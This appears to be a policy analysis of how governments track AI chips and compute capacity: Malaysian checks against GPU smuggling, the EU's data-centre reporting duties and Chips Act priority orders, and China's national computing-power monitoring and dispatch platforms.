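The simplest check is to compare what data centres declare with what chip makers have sold. If Nvidia's partners delivered 50,000 GPUs to Malaysia in a year and operators there declared 40,000, officials would know to look for the other 10,000.

The records are much less useful for finding a chip that a buyer has resold. *NVIDIA Expands Export Control Measures With Hardware Tracking For Non-US Neocloud Providers* describes how Bloomberg found Nvidia hardware in a Shanghai data centre. Gigabyte, the manufacturer, confirmed that it had shipped the servers to a Malaysian customer, which it did not name. The sales record correctly showed the sale to Malaysia but not the servers' later move to Shanghai.

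Johari has urged Nvidia to disclose who buys its GPUs, and he plans to check customs declarations for chips leaving Malaysia. These checks can catch a company that openly exports chips without a permit, but they are of little help if the company labels its servers as something else.

### What an electricity meter can show

Malaysia also wants to know how much power each data centre uses. If a site draws a steady 16.8 megawatts, about 7 megawatts reach the chips, based on Epoch AI's estimate that a whole facility uses about 2.4 watts per watt of chip power. Nvidia rates the H100 at 700 watts and the newer B200 at 1,000, so the site could be running 10,000 H100s or 7,000 B200s. The B200s would have about 60 percent more computing power, measured by TPP.

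The uncertainty grows once the other assumptions vary, because chips often draw less than their rated power and some buildings need less cooling than others:

| What the inspector assumes about a 16.8-megawatt site | If all are H100s | If all are B200s |
|---|---|---|
| Chips at full rated power, 2.4 watts in total per chip watt | 10,000 | 7,000 |
| Chips at full rated power, 2.0 watts in total per chip watt | 12,000 | 8,400 |
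| Chips at 70 percent of rated power, 2.4 watts in total per chip watt | about 14,300 | 10,000 |

A declaration that named the chip model would remove one source of doubt, but Tom's Hardware notes that Johari has not said whether operators must give models or serial numbers. Even if operators named the model, smuggling could go unnoticed. An operator with 10,000 H100s running at 70 percent of their rated power could ship 3,000 to China and run the rest at full power. It would use 4.9 megawatts in both cases, so its electricity bill would stay the same.

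Electricity figures are better for detecting large gaps between the chips declared and the chips running. A site that declares 10,000 H100s and draws one megawatt in total cannot be running most of them. The idle chips may still be in crates, since months can pass between import and installation, but officials would have good reason to visit.

Johari also wants operators to pay for all the electricity capacity they reserve. An operator that books 100 megawatts and uses 50 would pay for 100. The aim is to stop companies from booking power years before they need it. The charge might also make declarations more accurate, because operators that exaggerated their plans would pay for capacity they did not use.

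### Inspections and serial numbers

An inspector who visits the site can compare the serial numbers on the machines with those in the declaration and in the manufacturer's records. The inspector doesn't need to check every chip. If a fraction *f* of the declared chips is missing and the inspector picks *n* of them at random, the chance of finding at least one missing is about

1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*.

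If 3,000 of 10,000 chips are missing, a sample of 10 has a 97 percent chance of including at least one of them. If only 5 percent are missing, the inspector needs to sample 59 chips for a 95 percent chance. Sampling works only if the inspector chooses the serial numbers and sees those chips before anyone can bring in replacements. The 95 eight-chip servers needed to hold more than 758 H100s would fit in one large lorry, so a company with several sites could show the same machines twice unless inspectors visited all the sites at once.

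A serial number identifies a chip but not its user. Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company, is under investigation in the United States and Singapore over suspected diversion of chips, and denies wrongdoing. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, defended the company's dealings with Megaspeed by saying Nvidia had "counted every one" of the GPUs. A complete count is good evidence that no chips had been smuggled by the day of the visit, but it cannot rule out remote use by a company in China. Inspectors would need customer accounts, payment records and perhaps network logs to detect such use.

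### Chips that report where they are

Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software could make some visits unnecessary. Data centres install it on their servers, and it sends information on each GPU's condition to a service run by Nvidia. It began in 2025 as an optional service for managing large numbers of GPUs. Nvidia then reportedly required it of cloud companies in Southeast Asia that wanted official partner status.

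On 30 November 2026 Nvidia said that it would require "neoclouds" outside the United States, cloud firms that specialise in renting out AI chips, to use its Fleet Intelligence tool. Business Standard's *Nvidia tightens AI chip export controls a day before Huang's testimony* quotes Nvidia as saying that these firms will use it to "verify the identity and location of their products for BIS audits". The tool covers more than 100,000 GPUs so far, about as many as one very large cluster holds. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* points out that Nvidia has not disclosed how it will enforce the requirement or what happens to firms that ignore it.

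One way to locate a chip is to time its replies to a server. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if a server in Singapore gets a reply within one millisecond of its request, the chip is at most 100 kilometres away. Shanghai is about 3,800 kilometres from Singapore, so a reply from there takes at least 38 milliseconds. A smuggler can add to that delay but cannot reduce it. Tom's Hardware reports that Nvidia has used such delays, together with other data from its GPUs, to estimate where they are.

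The method fails if another computer answers in the chip's place. To prevent this, the chip has to sign its reply with a secret key that never leaves it. Fleet Intelligence already has a similar check, in which the GPU signs a report on its own state and Nvidia verifies the signature. Nvidia says this works on its two newest generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, but not on Hopper, the generation that includes the H100 and H200. Many of the chips in dispute are Hopper chips, so an inspector would still have to check them in person.

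It is also hard to tell why a GPU has stopped reporting, because it may be broken, disconnected or in another country. The Chip Security Act, a bill in Congress, would require security mechanisms on exported chips. The Semiconductor Industry Association opposed it, calling the mechanisms "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" and warning that they could undermine trust in American chips (SIA, 2026). The objection about trust is serious for a country like Malaysia, whose data centres would send information about their equipment to an American company for American audits. The claim that the technology is untested looks weaker now that Nvidia is making its own version mandatory for some customers.

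### What satellites miss

Analysts can use satellite images without the operator's cooperation. The cooling equipment visible in the images gives a rough upper limit on a site's power use, and therefore on the number of chips inside. For example, a site with cooling for 20 megawatts isn't running 100,000 H100s. But the images don't show the chip model or whether the halls are full.

Satellites are useful for finding undeclared giant sites, but they are a poor fit for the American threshold. Ninety-five servers need only about two dozen racks, which could stand in one room of a building that also houses ordinary computers, so inspectors enforcing the November rule have to look for single rooms.

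### An international chip registry

Malaysia and the United States each hold part of the information they need, in separate records. BIS will have the monthly reports and licence applications, while Malaysia has customs declarations and access to the buildings. Johari has offered to tell American officials where particular GPUs are if they ask, and wants the United States to tell Malaysia which companies plan to import them.

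An international registry would keep chip records in one place. The manufacturer would enter each chip's serial number, model and first buyer as it left the factory. Every later owner would report when a chip was sold, moved to another site or scrapped, and inspectors would check random samples. The registry could also use other monitoring methods to choose which sites to inspect, such as those where power use had dropped sharply or chips had stopped reporting. Recording who rents the chips would take much more work, since tenants can change by the hour.

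How much international cooperation a chip registry requires depends on its purpose. If the aim is to stop American chips from reaching China, the United States, Taiwan (where most of the chips are made) and the main importing countries could run a useful registry among themselves. They would have to share commercial secrets and let foreign officials, or an international body, into private data centres. Importers might agree because they want the chips, and if a government refused, its companies might no longer be able to buy them.

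Belfield's proposals for international AI institutions take the nuclear system as their model. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons accept inspections and in return can obtain civilian nuclear technology. The same bargain over chips would work only while the registry's members remained the main source of good chips. China makes its own AI chips, and as they improve, other countries would have less reason to accept the bargain.

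A registry meant to let governments halt dangerous AI development, as Barnett and Scher want, would need nearly all large holders of chips to take part, including China and the United States. Both countries would have to open their most sensitive data centres to inspectors the other side trusted. Governments would also have to find the millions of chips sold before the registry began, many of which have since changed hands.

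The United States is asking for much more openness abroad than it requires at home, where the hyperscalers that own most of the world's AI compute have no general duty to report it. A registry without their domestic sites could still help catch smugglers in Malaysia, but would miss a large share of existing chips.

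## Data-centre reporting and emergency chip orders in the European Union

The European Union has a reporting duty and a supply duty in force, but they are in separate laws that apply to different industries. Since 2024, an energy-saving law has required data centres to report their size and energy use every year. The Chips Act allows the European Commission, the Union's executive, to make some chip factories put certain customers first during a severe shortage. The Commission cannot use the Act to order computing time from a data centre, and chip factories have no duty to report their capacity until a crisis has officially begun.

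### What a data centre has to report

Article 12 of the European Union's Energy Efficiency Directive, *Directive (EU) 2023/1791* (2023), creates the reporting duty, and the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1364* (2024) sets out the details. The duty covers data centres whose servers, storage and network equipment have a combined rated power of at least 500 kilowatts. Five of Nvidia's standard racks, with 360 AI chips in total, would pass that threshold. The abandoned American rule would have started at about 50,000 H100s, even on its stricter reading. The directive exempts data centres that serve only defence or civil protection.

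Operators file a separate report for each site. They name the owner and operator, the municipality and the month in which the site opened, and describe its backup power and cooling. They also report its rated power, floor area, water use, reused heat, renewable energy, total energy consumption and the energy used by the computers alone. The Commission uses these figures to calculate efficiency ratios. If a site uses 12 million kilowatt-hours in a year and its computers use 10 million of them, its "power usage effectiveness" is 1.2.

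The first reports, covering 2023, were due on 15 September 2024. Since then, reports have been due each 15 May for the previous calendar year, so a cluster that starts up in January 2026 need not appear in any report until May 2027. If a site's rated power changes during the year, the operator reports a weighted average, which is 15 megawatts for a data centre that grows from 10 to 20 megawatts on 1 July. The average makes sense for calculating annual efficiency, but an agency looking for capacity would want the latest figure.

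Reports go to a national platform if the member state has one, and otherwise to the Commission's European database. The Commission can see every report, and each government can see those from its own territory. Both must keep individual reports confidential. The public sees only totals and averages for each country and for the Union. The Commission publishes an average for a size or type of data centre only if at least three sites are in that group.

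### How many reported

The European Commission's *Assessment of the energy performance and sustainability of data centres in EU* (2025), which the consultancy EY and two research partners wrote, counted 770 reporting data centres by June 2025. It estimated that the Union had 2,199 in all. The differences between countries were very large:

| Member state | Estimated data centres | Reporting data centres | Share |
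|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 456 | 335 | 73% |
| France | 264 | 133 | 50% |
| Netherlands | 192 | 85 | 44% |
| Italy | 178 | 23 | 13% |
| Spain | 165 | 42 | 25% |
| Ireland | 123 | 18 | 15% |
| Sweden | 103 | 7 | 7% |
| All 27 states | 2,199 | 770 | 35% |

Cyprus, Czechia, Estonia, Romania, Slovakia and Slovenia had no usable reports. Estonia sent data for three sites, but as ranges instead of exact figures.

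The compliance rate is unknown, although the assessment's conclusion treats 35 percent as the rate. The estimate of 2,199 data centres rests largely on an online directory in which data centres list themselves voluntarily, and it includes sites too small to have a duty to report. Only 608 of the 770 reporting sites gave a rated power above the 500-kilowatt threshold. If all 2,199 data centres were above the threshold, the compliance rate would be 28 percent, and if only half were, it would be 55 percent. The Union began collecting reports without first registering the sites required to submit them, and no government could supply a complete list of the data centres on its territory, so nobody can say which figure is closer.

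### Entries that cannot be right

The consultants also tested whether the entries were plausible, and judged about 77 percent of the reporting data centres reliable. Sites did worst on a check that divides the energy their computers used in a year by the computers' rated power, which gives the number of hours they would have run at full power. Nearly a third of sites failed, many with results below 50 hours or above 8,760, the number of hours in a year.

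Rated power is the database's closest measure of installed capacity, so errors in it matter to any agency that wants to know how much computing a country has. The average reporting site had a rated power of 17,075 kilowatts, while the median was only 1,287. The average site's computers used about 15.5 million kilowatt-hours, equivalent to running at full power for 905 hours, or a tenth of the year. Data centres do not leave expensive equipment that idle. More likely, a few operators entered the wrong units. If the operator of one 3-megawatt site entered its power in watts, the database would record it as 3 gigawatts, which would add about 4,000 kilowatts to the average of 750 sites.

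Other operators left the important fields blank. In the second round, 104 Dutch data centres reported, 24 more than the year before. But Uptime Institute's *Incomplete data threatens effectiveness of EED* (2025) found that 27 percent of them, with 48 percent of the floor space, did not give their total energy use and that of their computers. (EED stands for the Energy Efficiency Directive, and the Uptime Institute certifies data centres and advises their operators.)

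The European database did not check entries automatically when operators typed them in. The Commission's consultants were preparing checks that would warn an operator at once if a figure fell outside the expected range. These checks would catch the gigawatt error, but not a wrong figure within that range.

### Why operators did not report

Some operators could not comply. Dietrich (2025), in *Remaining EED reporting deficiencies need immediate attention*, noted that at the end of January 2025, more than four months after the first deadline, 21 member states had not passed the national rules that reporting required. Three had not named the official who controls access to the database. Of the six countries with national laws, only Germany and the Netherlands had penalties for failing to report.

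The Commission responded to missing reports by sending reminders, holding workshops and asking trade associations to pass on invitations. Its consultants wrote to national authorities and associations in countries with few or no reports, and received one reply. Their assessment mentions penalties in some national laws but describes no case in which a government fined a data centre. The Commission had no list of individual sites, so it could not easily have followed up with them.

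Many operators also lacked the information. More than half of the reporting sites were colocation centres, which depend on their tenants for much of it. According to Dietrich, several large cloud companies and business customers refused contract clauses requiring them to give their landlords the data. Some thought compliance was solely the landlord's responsibility. One operator considered sending its tenants a general letter asking for figures, hoping that nobody would answer.

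Several hyperscalers went further and refused to report to the database or to their landlords. They also told landlords not to report any building where the hyperscaler was the only tenant. They were worried about secrecy, and the Commission replied in an email of 2 February 2025 that the database was confidential and secure. But the operators' main concern was that other countries would follow the Netherlands, which had passed a law making the reports public and had posted all the 2024 forms online.

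The directive requires member states to make data centres publish basic information about their energy performance, except for trade secrets, but the delegated regulation requires governments to treat each site's report as commercially confidential. The Commission's assurance about its own database could not guarantee what a national parliament would do. Uptime Institute's *Coverage and quality concerns persist in EU's EED data* (2026) found that worries about confidentiality had also compromised the second round of reporting.

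Dietrich suggests requiring whoever runs the servers to report their capacity directly, under an anonymous identifier, above a threshold of perhaps 100 to 250 kilowatts. This would solve the problem for data-centre landlords and probably ease some of their tenants' fears. But an agency that needed chips would learn only that some unnamed company had them, unless a trusted official could match the identifiers to companies.

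### The database does not count AI chips

The regulation requires operators to report computing capacity, but in a form that is of little use for AI. Operators add up their servers' scores on a standard performance test called SERT, which mainly tests ordinary processors. The consultants suspected that this measure could not capture the performance of servers built around graphics chips. According to Dietrich, operators also need only report servers installed after 6 June 2024, so even a careful report would leave out most of the older servers.

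Dietrich found that operators did not understand the measure either. Equinix, a large colocation company, told its tenants to report performance per watt when the regulation asks for performance. Adding up these figures would be meaningless, because a site that doubled its servers would still have the same performance per watt.

A 10-megawatt hall of AI chips and a 10-megawatt hall of banking servers can therefore look much the same in the database. The best clue is rated power divided by floor area, since AI racks draw far more power than ordinary ones, but more than a tenth of reporting sites had implausible values for that ratio. The reports also omit how much of the equipment is available. Operators report how much battery power they have offered to the grid, but no other capacity they have made available to others.

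The Commission wanted to measure energy efficiency, so these gaps do not mean the law failed in its purpose. Industry complains that the data are not good enough even for that purpose. Before the first reporting round, DIGITALEUROPE, a trade association for technology companies, asked for a simpler set of indicators, citing "significant legal uncertainty" (DIGITALEUROPE, 2024). The final regulation partly met this request by letting operators leave out some indicators in the first year if they explained the technical reason.

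The dispute then moved to how the Commission would use the results. It plans a public sustainability label for data centres and, later, minimum standards. DIGITALEUROPE's *Position paper on rating and reporting scheme for data centres* (2026) calls meaningful performance standards premature and potentially harmful, and recommends phasing them in as evidence improves, although some of the industry's largest companies withheld that evidence. The Commission has gone more slowly on standards, and a study of whether they are needed is due by 2027, according to Energy Connects' *EU sets energy standards for data centres amid soaring power demand*. Aaj TV's *EU plans energy standards for data centres* reports that the Commission also delayed the label in June 2026, partly because officials disagreed about how to treat data centres that run on nuclear power.

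### How a chip crisis would begin

The supply power dates from September 2023, the same month as the energy directive, when the Chips Act (Regulation 2023/1781) took effect. The European Union passed the act after the chip shortages of the pandemic. Its emergency powers apply only during a "crisis stage", which can begin only if two conditions hold. Serious disruptions to supply or trade must have caused significant shortages of chips or of the materials for making them. Those shortages must also keep critical sectors, such as energy, transport or health, from getting or repairing essential products, to the point of serious harm.

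The Commission first weighs the evidence and consults the European Semiconductor Board, which represents all member states. It can then propose the crisis stage to the Council, where national ministers decide by qualified majority, a weighted vote in which no single country has a veto. The stage lasts up to 12 months, and the Council can extend it. All the emergency measures lapse when it ends.

Before a crisis, governments can ask chip companies for information, but answering is voluntary. During a crisis, the Commission can require companies in the supply chain to report their production capacity and any current disruptions. It can also issue priority-rated orders or, if at least two member states ask, buy chips on their behalf.

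### Which factories must accept a priority order

The European priority-rated order resembles the American instrument of the same name and overrides obligations under both private and public law, but it applies to far fewer companies. The Act binds mainly plants that hold one of two titles, "integrated production facility" or "open EU foundry". A company must apply for the title, which brings faster permits and early access to publicly funded pilot production lines. In return, it accepts that the Commission may put an order at the front of its queue. No plant held either title in the Act's first two years. The first four projects to receive one were announced on 16 October 2025 (Design & Reuse, 2025).

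Orders can also go to chip companies that agreed to the possibility when they took public money, and to companies in the Union that have received a priority order from a foreign government, such as the United States. The second group must tell the Commission about the foreign order, and if that order significantly harms critical sectors in Europe, the Commission can make them fill European orders too.

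The Commission must treat such an order as a last resort. The buyer must belong to a critical sector or supply one, and must show that it could not avoid the shortage despite taking reasonable precautions. The Commission hears the factory before it decides. It may not issue the order if the factory lacks the capacity or technical ability to fill it, even with priority over other orders, or if the order would impose an unreasonable economic burden and particular hardship. The decision sets a deadline and, where relevant, the product and quantity. The order must be filled at a "fair and reasonable price", but the Act has no formula for this, so a company and the Commission could easily disagree about whether the price should follow the old contracts or the much higher prices of a shortage.

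Suppose a factory makes 10,000 wafers a month, all for a carmaker, and a priority order for hospital equipment takes 3,000. The factory is not liable to the carmaker for those 3,000. If it uses the order as an excuse to hold back 5,000, the carmaker can still claim for the other 2,000, because the Act excuses only the breaches that the order made necessary. Article 26, which governs these orders, provides no compensation for the 3,000, so the displaced customer bears that loss, as the long-term cloud customers did in the earlier example.

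### The price of saying no

A factory that deliberately or with gross negligence fails to prioritise an order faces a penalty of up to 1.5 percent of its daily turnover for each working day. For a company with annual sales of €2 billion, that is at most about €82,000 a day, or about €5 million over three months. The fine for giving false, incomplete or late information is at most €300,000. The limits are lower for small and medium-sized companies.

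These amounts create a bad incentive. A factory that expects an order to cost it €10 million in lost business would save money by refusing and paying the €5 million. It would save more by telling the Commission beforehand that it has no suitable capacity, because the Commission may not issue an order to a factory with insufficient capacity. If the Commission later finds that the answer was false, it must show intent or gross negligence to impose a fine, and that fine is small compared with the saving. Priority orders depend on accurate reports, but the Act's penalties are much lower for inaccurate reports than for refused orders.

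The Commission already examines a plant's business plan when the company applies for one of these titles, so it has some information. But it cannot tell from a plan for a new factory which machines will be free in a given month five years later.

### No crisis stage so far

The Council appears never to have activated the crisis stage, so the Commission has not been able to issue a priority order under the Act. The European Commission's *Chips Act 2.0* (2026), a proposal to replace the law, draws on an evaluation that runs to November 2025. It describes board meetings, early-warning work and a 2025 exercise in which governments simulated a chip shortage. The Commission also acknowledges that the Union knows too little about chip supply chains to be well prepared for a crisis.

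The Act came closest to a real test in autumn 2025. The Dutch government used an old national law to take powers over decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker in the Netherlands. China then blocked exports of the chips that Nexperia finishes there, and European carmakers warned that production might stop. A priority order would probably have helped little, since a European factory could have filled it only if it made an equivalent part. The first four plants also received their titles in those same weeks.

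The powers would help even less with AI chips. The Commission acknowledges that the Union makes less than 10 percent of the world's semiconductors and depends almost entirely on the United States and Asia for the most advanced ones, including AI chips. It cannot give a priority order to a factory in Taiwan. Its most useful crisis tool for AI chips would be joint purchasing. The Union could then place a larger order than one ministry could, but it would still be in the same queue as the hyperscalers.

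The Internal Market Emergency and Resilience Act (Regulation 2024/2747), which has applied since May 2026, covers other crises that disrupt trade inside the Union, such as a pandemic. It leaves semiconductors to the Chips Act. The Council again has to declare an emergency, for up to six months at a time. The Commission can then ask companies to provide information and give priority to scarce goods. A company may decline, whereas a plant that receives a Chips Act order has to fill it. The Council does not appear to have declared an emergency under this law either.

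### What the 2026 proposals would change

The Commission proposed the new Chips Act on 3 June 2026. It would keep priority orders and bind much the same groups, but a single title, "European semiconductor technology initiative", would replace the old two. A plant that lost its title would stay subject to orders until the title was originally due to expire, so a company could not avoid them by abandoning its commitments as a shortage approached.

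The main change is a platform where chip companies would share aggregated data about their supply chains, leaving out anything commercially sensitive. The Commission would spend about €70 million on it. Companies that join would not have to answer the Commission's individual requests. This may well persuade more of them to take part, but the Commission would lose detail it needs to issue a priority order. Aggregated data can show that Europe is short of a type of power chip, and perhaps that spare capacity exists somewhere, but the Commission has to address its order to a particular factory.

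The explanatory text is unclear about when companies would have to answer. One passage allows requests for information once there is an alert, and another only after the crisis stage has begun. Starting at the alert would be better, because the Commission could look for spare capacity before the shortage was at its worst. According to the text, each request would cost a large company up to ten working days, or about €2,800.

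One objection to compulsory orders is that they restrict the freedom to run a business. The Commission answers that it would use them only in a crisis, that a company could ask for a review and that no other measure would be as effective. The objection is weak for factories that applied for a title and its benefits. It is stronger for a company that receives a European order only because a foreign government sent one first, since that company agreed to neither order.

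The Commission proposed the Cloud and AI Development Act in the same June package. Jones Day's *Green Data Centers Pioneering Energy Efficiency and Sustainability in the EU* (2026) says the Act aims to triple the Union's data-centre capacity within five to seven years, through simpler permits and possibly state aid, on condition that the sites use energy and water efficiently. The Commission also wants every member state to have zones with faster approval for data centres. *EU's data centre expansion will fast-track profits and power*, from SOMO, a Dutch group that investigates multinational companies, objects that American technology companies and investors would benefit most. None of these measures would require a provider to count its AI chips or hand over computing time.

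The Union could still follow the Chips Act by giving faster permits and state aid only to data centres that agree to accept priority orders for computing time in an emergency. Hyperscalers, which have the most chips, would be the hardest to attract because they can usually build without European subsidies. Several have already refused to report even their electricity use. Faster permits might attract them more than money would, especially where they are waiting for a grid connection. The Commission would also need a measure of AI capacity, which its present database does not contain.

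## China's national monitoring and dispatch of computing power

China counts AI chips, which the European database does not, and has connected many of the data centres that hold them to government platforms. Officials can monitor about two thirds of the country's AI computing capacity through one of these platforms, but can direct work to much less of it. The published rules do not oblige private providers to supply computing time when an agency asks.

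Chinese statistics measure AI capacity in PFLOPS, or quadrillions of 16-bit operations per second. One H100 provides almost exactly one PFLOPS. The national total reached 2.185 million PFLOPS at the end of June 2026, up 177 percent in a year, according to *全国一体化算力监测落地 算力网建设提速* (2026), a report in the state financial newspaper 经济参考报. That is equivalent to about 2.2 million H100s, less than half of Epoch AI's estimate for Google alone.

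### Four systems and two authorities

China's "national integrated computing-power network" is a programme to build data centres, fibre cables and power supply around eight regional hubs. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the country's economic planning agency, leads it together with the National Data Administration, which works under the NDRC. The same two agencies run the network's monitoring and dispatch platform, software they use to observe data centres and route work to some of them.

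The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology has a separate interconnection system, in which one national node, regional nodes and nodes for particular industries give each block of computing capacity a unique identifier so that customers can find it. By September 2026 the ministry had approved 17 regional nodes. It also directs the China Computing Platform, which registers data centres, gathers monitoring data from the provinces and has an online "supermarket" where providers list what they sell.

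| System | Who runs it | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| National integrated computing-power network | NDRC and National Data Administration | Builds and links data centres, cables and power supply |
| Monitoring and dispatch platform | NDRC and National Data Administration | Observes data centres and routes work to some of them |
| Interconnection nodes | Industry ministry, with local authorities | Issue identifiers, list capacity and match it with users |
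| China Computing Platform | Industry ministry, with provinces and companies | Registers data centres, collects monitoring data and hosts a marketplace |

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (中国信通院, 2026), a research institute under the industry ministry, studied how to link computing networks. Its report, *算力互联网体系架构研究报告*, describes other, separate networks for particular regions and industries, and users who cannot find computing capacity, move work to it or use it well.

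### What providers have to report

In January 2025 Shanghai's industry commission carried out the industry ministry's annual survey in the city. *关于开展 2024 年本市算力资源摸底工作的通知* (上海市经济和信息化委员会, 2025) gave companies a week to register on the China Computing Platform every centre with more than 100 standard racks. A standard rack is 2.5 kilowatts, so the threshold is 250 kilowatts, which is half the European one and less than the power of three of Nvidia's racks.

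Three months later the NDRC, the ministry and the National Data Administration jointly ordered a national census. The Shanghai version, 上海市经济和信息化委员会's *关于开展本市算力摸底工作的通知* (2025), covered data centres that companies had built, were building or planned to build. Companies had to report their computing capacity, the number of chips, the share made in China, how full the racks were, investment and energy efficiency, all as of midnight on 31 March. They had until 22 April, five days after the date of the notice, to deliver two stamped paper copies and a USB stick.

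Companies could not normally change a figure once they had filed it. This rule may make companies more careful, but it also leaves honest mistakes in the data. The commission said it would trace errors and hold companies to account, but the notice does not mention a fine. The listed items do not include the number of chips free to rent, so the census measured installed capacity much better than available capacity.

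A single-day census also goes out of date quickly. If capacity grows by 177 percent a year, it grows by about two thirds in six months.

### From forms to automatic readings

The ministry responded with a notice in January 2026, which 王 and 孙 (2026) summarised for state television in *工业和信息化部:全面开展算力态势感知自动化监测工作*. By the end of the year, all 31 provinces and the most important computing companies were to send their data automatically through the China Computing Platform. They would join in two batches, and the ministry would set up data quality checks.

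The work has moved faster than planned. The target was to connect all 31 provinces by 2028, and ten had connected their platforms by August 2025 (Zhu, 2025, *First 10 Provinces Connect to China's National Computing Power Platform*). All 31 had connected by September 2026, according to the state news agency Xinhua (周, 2026, *我国实现一体化算力统筹监测*). The Xinhua report also lists unclear capacity figures and late monitoring among the problems the country had faced, which suggests that the ministry did not think the manual forms had given it a reliable or current count.

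Automatic readings can detect chips that are running, but not chips that a company has never plugged in. If the provider's own software produces the readings, the provider could falsify them, so officials would still need to check them against outside evidence such as electricity and sales records. The ministry does not appear to have published error rates like those the European Commission's consultants found.

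A province's platform can be connected without receiving data from every data centre in the province. Automatic monitoring cannot replace forms altogether, because it cannot capture a company's investment or its plans for new buildings.

### How a provider in Shanghai joins

A company in Shanghai with 2,000 AI chips, enough to pass the 100-rack threshold, has to register and answer the census. If it wants the government's help in finding customers, it can also apply to become an official supplier.

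In June 2026, Shanghai's data bureau and communications administration invited applications for computing power partnerships (上海市数据局, *关于征集第一批算力生态合作伙伴的通知*, 2026). Suppliers had to be established in the city, have a good credit record and be able to run computing facilities. They also had to promise to connect to the city's platforms, report the type and scale of their capacity, and provide stable service to users in Shanghai. Partnerships would normally last at least a year.

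Officials would then review each applicant's resources, technical ability and proposal, and publish the names of those they accepted. These companies would get introductions to customers and official recommendations. Those with good results might also get money or favourable policies, but the notice promises no fixed subsidy.

The notice also does not define "stable service". It sets no minimum number of chips, no required response time and no penalty for an outage. A supplier whose machines fail for a week has probably broken its promise, but neither side could tell from the notice what the supplier owes.

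The company would next register with an interconnection node. The ministry's plan for the system, *算力互联互通行动计划* (2025), calls for an identifier that works rather like a web address and records the owner, industry, location, type and specification of a block of capacity. According to the ministry's technical plan for the nodes, *国家算力互联互通节点建设方案*, software called an identifier gateway also passes live information about the capacity to a safety-monitoring system.

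The company could then list, for example, eight chips at a price per "card-hour", meaning one chip for one hour. Customers would search the listings by type, place and price. When a customer ordered, the platform would instruct the provider's system to open the machines to the customer. This requires much deeper access than monitoring, because the provider has to let an outside platform start and stop services on its equipment.

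China Mobile, a state-owned telecoms operator, went through these stages in Sichuan province. 中国信通院's *智能算力服务研究报告* (2026) describes a first stage of "shallow access", in which the regional platform showed more than 540 PFLOPS of the company's capacity and how much of it customers were using. In the second stage, "deep access", China Mobile marked which capacity others could dispatch and let the platform open and cancel services on its public cloud. Finally, it listed more than 20 configurations in an online market, where just over ten customers had placed orders. The capacity visible to officials was equivalent to roughly 545 H100s, but the report gives no figure for how much of it those customers used.

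### What is compulsory and what is a condition

Like registration and the census, some energy rules apply to companies because of what they own. For example, 上海市经济和信息化委员会's *关于组织开展 2026 年度工业节能监察工作的通知* (2026) orders inspections of computing facilities with at least 800 standard racks to check whether they meet mandatory limits on energy use.

By contrast, only companies that want to be official suppliers make the promises in the June call. Companies that want to run an industry node also accept conditions. 上海市经济和信息化委员会's *关于组织开展国家算力互联互通行业节点建设的通知* (2026) requires the company building the node to have registered capital of at least 50 million yuan, and usually requires the operator to hold a telecoms licence. Applicants that submit false documents cannot apply again, but losing the chance to run a node only matters to companies that want one.

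Local governments can still make participation hard to refuse. According to the 2026 report by 中国信通院, Shanghai uses strict safety supervision to bring computing centres into the interconnection system and has a filing procedure for companies that run dispatch platforms. A data centre that depends on the same local government for permits or subsidies may not feel free to stay out. But the published notices do not set the quantity a provider must supply or the price, both of which the state once set when it bought grain from farmers.

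### What officials can do with connected capacity

At the end of March 2026, the monitoring and dispatch platform had connected 1.37 million of the country's 1.88 million PFLOPS, or about 72 percent, according to the state broadcaster CGTN (2026). By late August it had connected 1.45 million, according to *全国一体化算力网加快构建 20余家算力调度主体入驻* (2026), a report by the business news service Yicai (第一财经). New data centres were opening faster than the agencies could connect them. The country had about 2.19 million PFLOPS by the end of June, so the connected share had fallen to about 66 percent, and probably lower, since building continued over the summer.

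Yicai's report describes the 1.45 million PFLOPS as "within the scope of monitoring". The agencies can see what capacity exists in that category and, where the connection is good enough, how busy it is. They can do more than monitor it only if the provider has opened its system to outside orders.

At the end of 2025, the platform monitored 1,129 facilities but could dispatch work to only 110,000 PFLOPS of computing power, according to official figures in Global Times' *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026). That was about 7 percent of the national total of 1.59 million PFLOPS. It was still equivalent to about 111,000 H100s, which would have passed the threshold of the abandoned American cluster rule if they had all been in one place.

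A ministry that needed 16,000 connected chips for a month could use monitoring data to find sites that were large enough and see which were busy. To get the chips, it would then have to ask, pay or rely on some other legal power, because connecting a site to the monitoring system does not itself displace any customers.

### How much computing has actually moved

Neither authority appears to have published how many chip-hours its platform has dispatched. In August 2026 the NDRC's platform was still in trial operation and served about a hundred uses, according to *中國首個全國產10萬卡AI超集群投用 算力相當全人類計算200年*, a report by the Hong Kong news site HK01. Over 20 companies that arrange computing for others joined the platform that month.

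By September 2026 the ministry's marketplace, the China Computing Platform, had more than 10,000 registered business users, about 2,000 listed products and over 200 suppliers. These figures don't measure sales, because a listing is only an offer and a registered user may never have bought anything.

李 (2026) reported in the newspaper Securities Daily that public AI computing services had reached 1.407 billion card-hours by December 2025. If all of that fell within one year, it would equal about 160,000 chips running without a break (1.407 billion ÷ 8,760 hours). The total seems to cover the market for rented AI computing in general, including customers who went straight to a cloud company.

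The clearest evidence of dispatch comes from the National Supercomputing Internet, a separate platform that links supercomputing and AI centres. It supplied about 10 billion core-hours in 2024, according to 环球网, a Chinese news site. That equals about 1.1 million cores, the calculating units in an ordinary processor, working all year. The figure can't be converted into a number of AI chips, because they do a different kind of work at very different speeds. More than 30 centres had joined, and a typical user ran work at about three of them.

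### Idle chips during a shortage

Some Chinese data centres were using only 20 to 30 percent of their capacity, according to BTW Media, a trade publication, which counted more than 100 cancelled projects in 18 months. Local governments had built centres in western provinces, where power is cheap, before finding customers. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) began a review, set minimum utilisation levels and barred local governments from small projects. 中国信通院's *人工智能算力基础设施赋能研究报告* (2025), a study of how AI centres serve industry, found that utilisation varied widely and that centres built by local governments or state investment companies had the most room for improvement.

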